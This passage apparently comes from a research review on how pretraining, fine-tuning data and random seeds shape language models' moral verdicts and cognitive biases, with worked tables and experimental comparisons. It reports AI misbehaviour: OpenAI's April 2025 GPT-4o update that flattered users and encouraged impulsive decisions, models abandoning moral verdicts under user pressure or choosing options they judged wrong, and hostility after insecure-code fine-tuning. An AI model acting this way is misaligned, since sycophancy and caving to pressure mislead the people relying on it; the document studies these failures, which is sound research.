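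Huang and Cai then tried to predict in which cases a finished model would change its verdict under pressure, after accounting for how often verdicts changed without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, which also uses the Llama 3.1 base, predicting from the checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining error. Predicting from the best of the other assistants built on the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same pretraining can thus differ greatly in which moral verdicts they change under pressure.

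The seed could have contributed a good deal to this difference, as could the data and methods. The other assistants differed from Tulu 3 in their data, training methods and random choices, whereas the DPO checkpoint is an earlier stage of the same training run and shares the chance events up to that point. Huang and Cai's uncertainty estimates cover the choice of moral cases but not variation between training runs. Repeating Tulu 3's post-training with a new seed would help to separate these causes. If the rerun predicted the original model's weak points about as well as the DPO checkpoint did, the data and method would explain most of them. A figure closer to 19% would mean that chance played a large part.

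Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, tested whether models choose the options they judge to be right. Each of 248 scenarios puts someone under pressure to break a moral rule. In one, a hospital worker could protect several jobs by reporting a false waiting time. The model answers once as an observer, who says which option is right, and once as the worker, who has to choose. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model picked an option it had judged wrong.

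Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant also acted against its own judgment more often under pressure, while Tulu 3, built on the same base model, showed no gap large enough for the test to detect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the post-training recipe determines whether the gap appears. The comparison does show that the base model alone does not determine this. But it includes only one finished model for each recipe, so it cannot show whether every run of Meta's recipe would produce the gap or every run of Tulu 3's would avoid it.

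### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Such a change reached the public in an update to ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

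One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This could happen without anyone intending to make the model more flattering. It would also have been hard to predict from testing each change separately, because a reward that does little harm alone can do more when other changes weaken the signal that limits its effect.

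The new version did well on most of OpenAI's evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. D'Amour and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and says it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

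OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the new feedback reward, or with the same rewards and another seed, so how much each change contributed remains uncertain. The seed may have made the update somewhat more or less flattering, but the feedback reward plausibly explains why the model shifted toward flattery.

The account also gives no figures for how much two runs of the same recipe differ in sycophancy or any other behaviour. Companies that train several candidates before a release, as the developers of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 did at some stages, could test them all on the same moral dilemmas and publish how often their verdicts differ. This would require no extra training. If some candidates differed only in their seeds, it would also measure how much chance affects the verdicts of a model that millions of people use.

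## Experiments that vary the base model and the fine-tuning data together

Researchers disagree about which stage of training gives a model its leanings. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances, but other experiments suggest that a model largely keeps its base model's leanings, whatever data it is fine-tuned on. An experiment can rank the base model, the fine-tuning data and the seed as sources of variation only if it varies all three and tests every combination.

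### A two-by-two table with several seeds

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two base models on two datasets, using three seeds for each combination, and counts how many of 100 acts each resulting model permits. These are imaginary results:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60, 62, 64 | 65, 67, 69 |
| Base model B | 48, 50, 52 | 53, 55, 57 |

Comparing finished models from two companies is like comparing only base model A fine-tuned on dataset 1 with base model B fine-tuned on dataset 2. These permit an average of 62 and 55 acts, but those two averages alone don't show whether the gap of 7 comes from the base model or the dataset. In the full table, B permits 12 fewer acts than A with either dataset, and dataset 2 adds 5 permitted acts with either base model, so the gap of 7 understates the difference between the base models. The standard deviation between seeds is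 2, so a single run per cell would give a much less certain estimate of the dataset's effect.

The table can also show an interaction, in which a dataset affects two base models differently. If base model B averaged 45 with dataset 2 instead of 55, dataset 2 would add 5 acts for A and remove 5 for B, so its average effect would be zero even though it changed both models.

### Datasets swapped between OLMo and T5

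Itzhak and colleagues used this design to study cognitive biases. They started with OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model, and T5-11B, an older Google model. OLMo had originally been fine-tuned on Tulu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three seeds, which gave twelve models. To save computing power, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

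The researchers tested 32 biases by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. For anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on a number mentioned earlier, both prompts ask a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. One prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model chooses larger shares after seeing that number, its anchoring score is positive. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each.

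The table gives the scores for all three seeds on four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Framing effect | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
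| Loss aversion | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

The base model determined the direction of belief bias, which was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs. The dataset mattered more for loss aversion, which was positive in every model trained on Tulu 2 and close to zero or negative in nearly every model trained on Flan. Status quo bias depended heavily on the seed. OLMo trained on Tulu 2 strongly favoured change with one seed (−0.53) and favoured leaving things as they were with another (0.27), although both runs scored 45% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

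Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as moderate, and only slightly greater than the variation in MMLU scores by subject, but it was large compared with the biases. In their published scores, the standard deviation between seeds averages 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the combination of base model and dataset, while the average size of a bias, after averaging over the seeds, is 0.07 to 0.11. A researcher with one run of each combination could easily have got the direction of many biases wrong.

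Averaging over seeds recovered part of a stable pattern. The three-seed averages correlated at 0.49 with the scores of the original fine-tuned OLMo and at 0.59 with those of the original Flan-T5. In about two thirds of cases, the combined result had the same direction as the original or was too close to it to distinguish. The originals are single runs, so chance variation in them lowers these correlations. They were also fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, and the original Flan-T5 had far more data.

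### Grouping the models

To compare the effects of base model and dataset across all the biases, the researchers treated each model as a list of 32 scores and measured the distances between the lists. They then checked whether the models formed tighter groups by base model or by dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score, calculated for each model and then averaged:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

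Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by base model gave a score of 0.104, by dataset 0.028 and at random 0.014. Only the base-model score was statistically significant. When the researchers compared the models on thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for dataset, and both were significant.

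The base model therefore had more influence than the dataset, but a silhouette of 0.104 is low. On average, two models with different base models were only 12% further apart than two with the same one. The base model accounts for about 20% of the squared variation in the twelve models' published scores, the dataset for 13%, their interaction for 11% and differences between seeds for 56%. A random division of the models into two equal groups would account for about 9%, so the evidence for an effect of the dataset is fairly weak. Some of the 56% must be noise in the tests. Still, for anyone who trains only one model, the seed will probably affect a typical bias score more than this choice of base model or dataset does.

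Itzhak and colleagues attribute the effect of the base model to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. T5 uses one part of its network to read the prompt and another to write the answer, while OLMo uses a single network for both. Size or architecture could affect how a model responds to an irrelevant number. A check on six publicly released models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which have similar architectures, partly addresses this. Grouping the six by base model gave a silhouette of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by dataset. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would have a one in ten chance of arising at random.

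Cognitive biases are also not moral judgments. The closest of the 32 to a question of values is in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 with the three seeds, so the seed determined whether the model showed a strong bias. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) applies a similar design to a moral topic, reasoning about animal welfare. It covers two base models, ten linguistic features, passages with and without each feature, and five seeds, for a total of 200 training runs. This many runs were feasible because each used only 100 passages.

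### When the post-training seed matters little

The results for refusals are quite different in the study by Chang and colleagues. Across all 25 pretraining datasets and 150 small models, the post-training seed again had little effect on which harmful requests a model refused. The average correlation was 0.984 with a new post-training seed and 0.811 with a new pretraining seed. How often a model refused depended strongly on the pretraining data. A new pretraining seed also reduced agreement more than a new fine-tuning seed did in the MultiBERTs and in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models.

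Two differences may explain the contrast with Itzhak and colleagues' results. The post-training seed set only the order of the examples in the refusal experiment, but it also set some starting weights in their LoRA runs. The refusal models were also trained directly to decline harmful requests, whereas Flan and Tulu 2 probably contain few clear examples of how to treat an irrelevant number, so models from different runs could more easily learn to treat one differently. The nurse's dilemma may be closer to the irrelevant-number case, since ordinary post-training data are unlikely to contain many examples like it.

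### Moral categories inside base models

Base models provide some evidence that pretraining shapes values. Christian and colleagues traced the different preferences of Llama and Gemma reward models back to the base models' word probabilities. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the base version of Llama already ranked words about agency higher, and words about communion lower, than the base version of Gemma did. One developer built reward models from both families using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

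In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five categories of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in the internal activity of seven base models and their assistant versions. For each category, they averaged the models' activity on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction associated with that category. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a category, such as loyalty, scored higher on that category's direction than comparison posts.

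All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so pretraining alone was enough for the models to distinguish the categories. At the low end, the two sets of posts must have overlapped almost completely, so the models distinguished some categories only weakly.

Post-training then changed this structure differently across models. The separation for care increased by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, and the separation for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen model, all five categories became less distinct. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively changes the moral structure that pretraining created.

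This is weaker evidence about verdicts than it may seem, because a model can represent a story as being about loyalty without judging the act right or wrong. Still, adding the directions to a model's activity changed its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in nearly every case. Yu and colleagues compared one base model and one assistant at a time, and each assistant had its own post-training recipe. They did not swap the recipes between base models or repeat any training, so the differences between Llama, Mistral and Qwen could come from the base model, the recipe or chance.

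In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of two Gemini models, then compared the results with the released versions. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of refusal, cheating and decisions in dilemmas about AI alignment, so the later stages of training had little effect on these measures. The team credits the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

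### Whether the fine-tuning data contain opinions

Fine-tuning data may change a model's leanings mainly when they contain answers to questions like those in the test. This would explain much of the disagreement between Itzhak and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, WildChat and Alpaca each had similar effects on the Llama and Qwen models, and both datasets contained many examples that took a stance on the test topics. Itzhak and colleagues used Flan and Tulu 2, which contained much less guidance about the biases they measured, so the base model and the seed had more influence.

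Liu and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since their models followed the mixture of opinions closely on questions in the training data and less closely on new ones. The reward model results also fit this explanation, since Christian and colleagues' preference data were not designed to teach a preference for freedom or love, and it took a great many examples to reduce the base model's leaning.

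The explanation should include more than explicit opinions in the data. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some models hostile, although the code contained no opinions about hurting people. A more accurate explanation is that the base model's leaning survives when the fine-tuning data do not push consistently against it, directly or indirectly.

Political stances are a poor test of whether a model learned its judgments from pretraining or fine-tuning, because the two sets of data usually lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues found that all six corpora in their study, including Olmo 3's two post-training datasets, leaned the same way on each of eight broad policies. The supervised fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight. An Olmo assistant that supports a larger welfare state could have learned this from either source. To find out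 which, researchers would need to fine-tune the same base model on data that lean the other way.

### Average levels and patterns across questions

Another possibility is that fine-tuning sets the average level of a behaviour while pretraining sets the pattern across questions. Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's average stance on each topic, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared whole lists of scores. Two assistants could become more neutral on average after the same fine-tuning and still differ on the questions where their base models differed.

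The refusal results partly support this, since they show that a model's average and its pattern can depend on different things. But all the models had the same post-training recipe, so the differences in their averages came from the pretraining data, not from fine-tuning.

Huang and Cai's study of moral verdicts under pressure is strong evidence against the proposed rule. In most of the models they followed, the average tendency to abandon a verdict was already present before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, the extra probability of dropping a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when examples of instructions and answers were introduced late in pretraining. The pattern of which moral verdicts changed mostly formed during post-training. For six assistants that shared a base model with others, using the base model to predict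 which verdicts would change under pressure reduced the error by at most 15%, while using the assistant's own checkpoint after DPO reduced it by 85% to 98%.

These percentages exclude whatever could be predicted from how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. If the verdicts of a base model and its assistant waver on the same difficult cases, that shared pattern is not counted as part of the base model's contribution. The base model may therefore contribute more to the full pattern of verdicts than 15% suggests. Even so, the DPO checkpoint scored far higher on the same test.

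The two studies of patterns are compatible because they varied different things. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training recipe, so the patterns could not differ because of the recipe. Huang and Cai compared assistants with the same base model and different recipes, so the base model could not explain the differences between them. They also found that the pattern changed less when training departed less from the base model. For five Olmo models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning or DPO, the base model removed 33% to 94% of the error.

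In an experiment on the nurse's dilemma, whether the base model or the fine-tuning data looked more important would therefore depend on the datasets. The base model would look more important if the datasets were two similar collections of general instructions, and less important if they gave opposite advice about confidentiality. So no single percentage describes how much of a model's moral judgment comes from pretraining.

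### Copies that start from the same weights

The base model may also persist because fine-tuning does not move the weights very far. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* develops an argument of this kind. A training process is path dependent if irrelevant details, such as the order of the examples, affect where it ends up. The argument relies on a test of whether two fine-tuned copies, A and B, have found the same sort of solution. A researcher builds models between them by mixing their weights:

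mixed weights = (1 − t) × weights of A + t × weights of B

Two fine-tuned copies are linearly connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. If the loss rises along the way, the copies lie in separate low-loss regions. Fine-tuned copies of BERT were often disconnected, whereas copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, were connected. The post suggests that thorough pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tuning run uses it. With less pretraining, several sets are about equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on chance.

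The post predicted that fine-tuning the largest language models of its time would be path dependent, because their pretraining stopped long before they had learned all they could. That may no longer apply. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on more than 800. If the argument is right, current models should respond more consistently to fine-tuning, and copies with different seeds should keep more of the base model's leanings.

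The very similar refusals of models with the same pretraining run fit this prediction. The results on cognitive biases fit less well, because the post counts T5 among the thoroughly pretrained models, yet T5 trained on Flan had the largest average variation between seeds of Itzhak and colleagues' four combinations. Those runs may have moved further from the base model than usual, since the post notes that a high learning rate can push copies into separate regions. Consistent with this explanation, Törnberg and colleagues found that lighter training left models with more similar answers. The argument is speculative, as its author acknowledges, and none of these experiments on values checked whether the models were linearly connected.

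Researchers could check this without further training by mixing the weights of two existing copies and measuring the loss. They could then test the original copies and the mixtures on the nurse dilemma. Two connected copies could still give different advice, because the loss depends on the training examples and the dilemma may not resemble any of them. For example, one copy could assign a 45% probability to telling the son and the other 55%, and the advice would flip halfway between them while the loss stayed flat.
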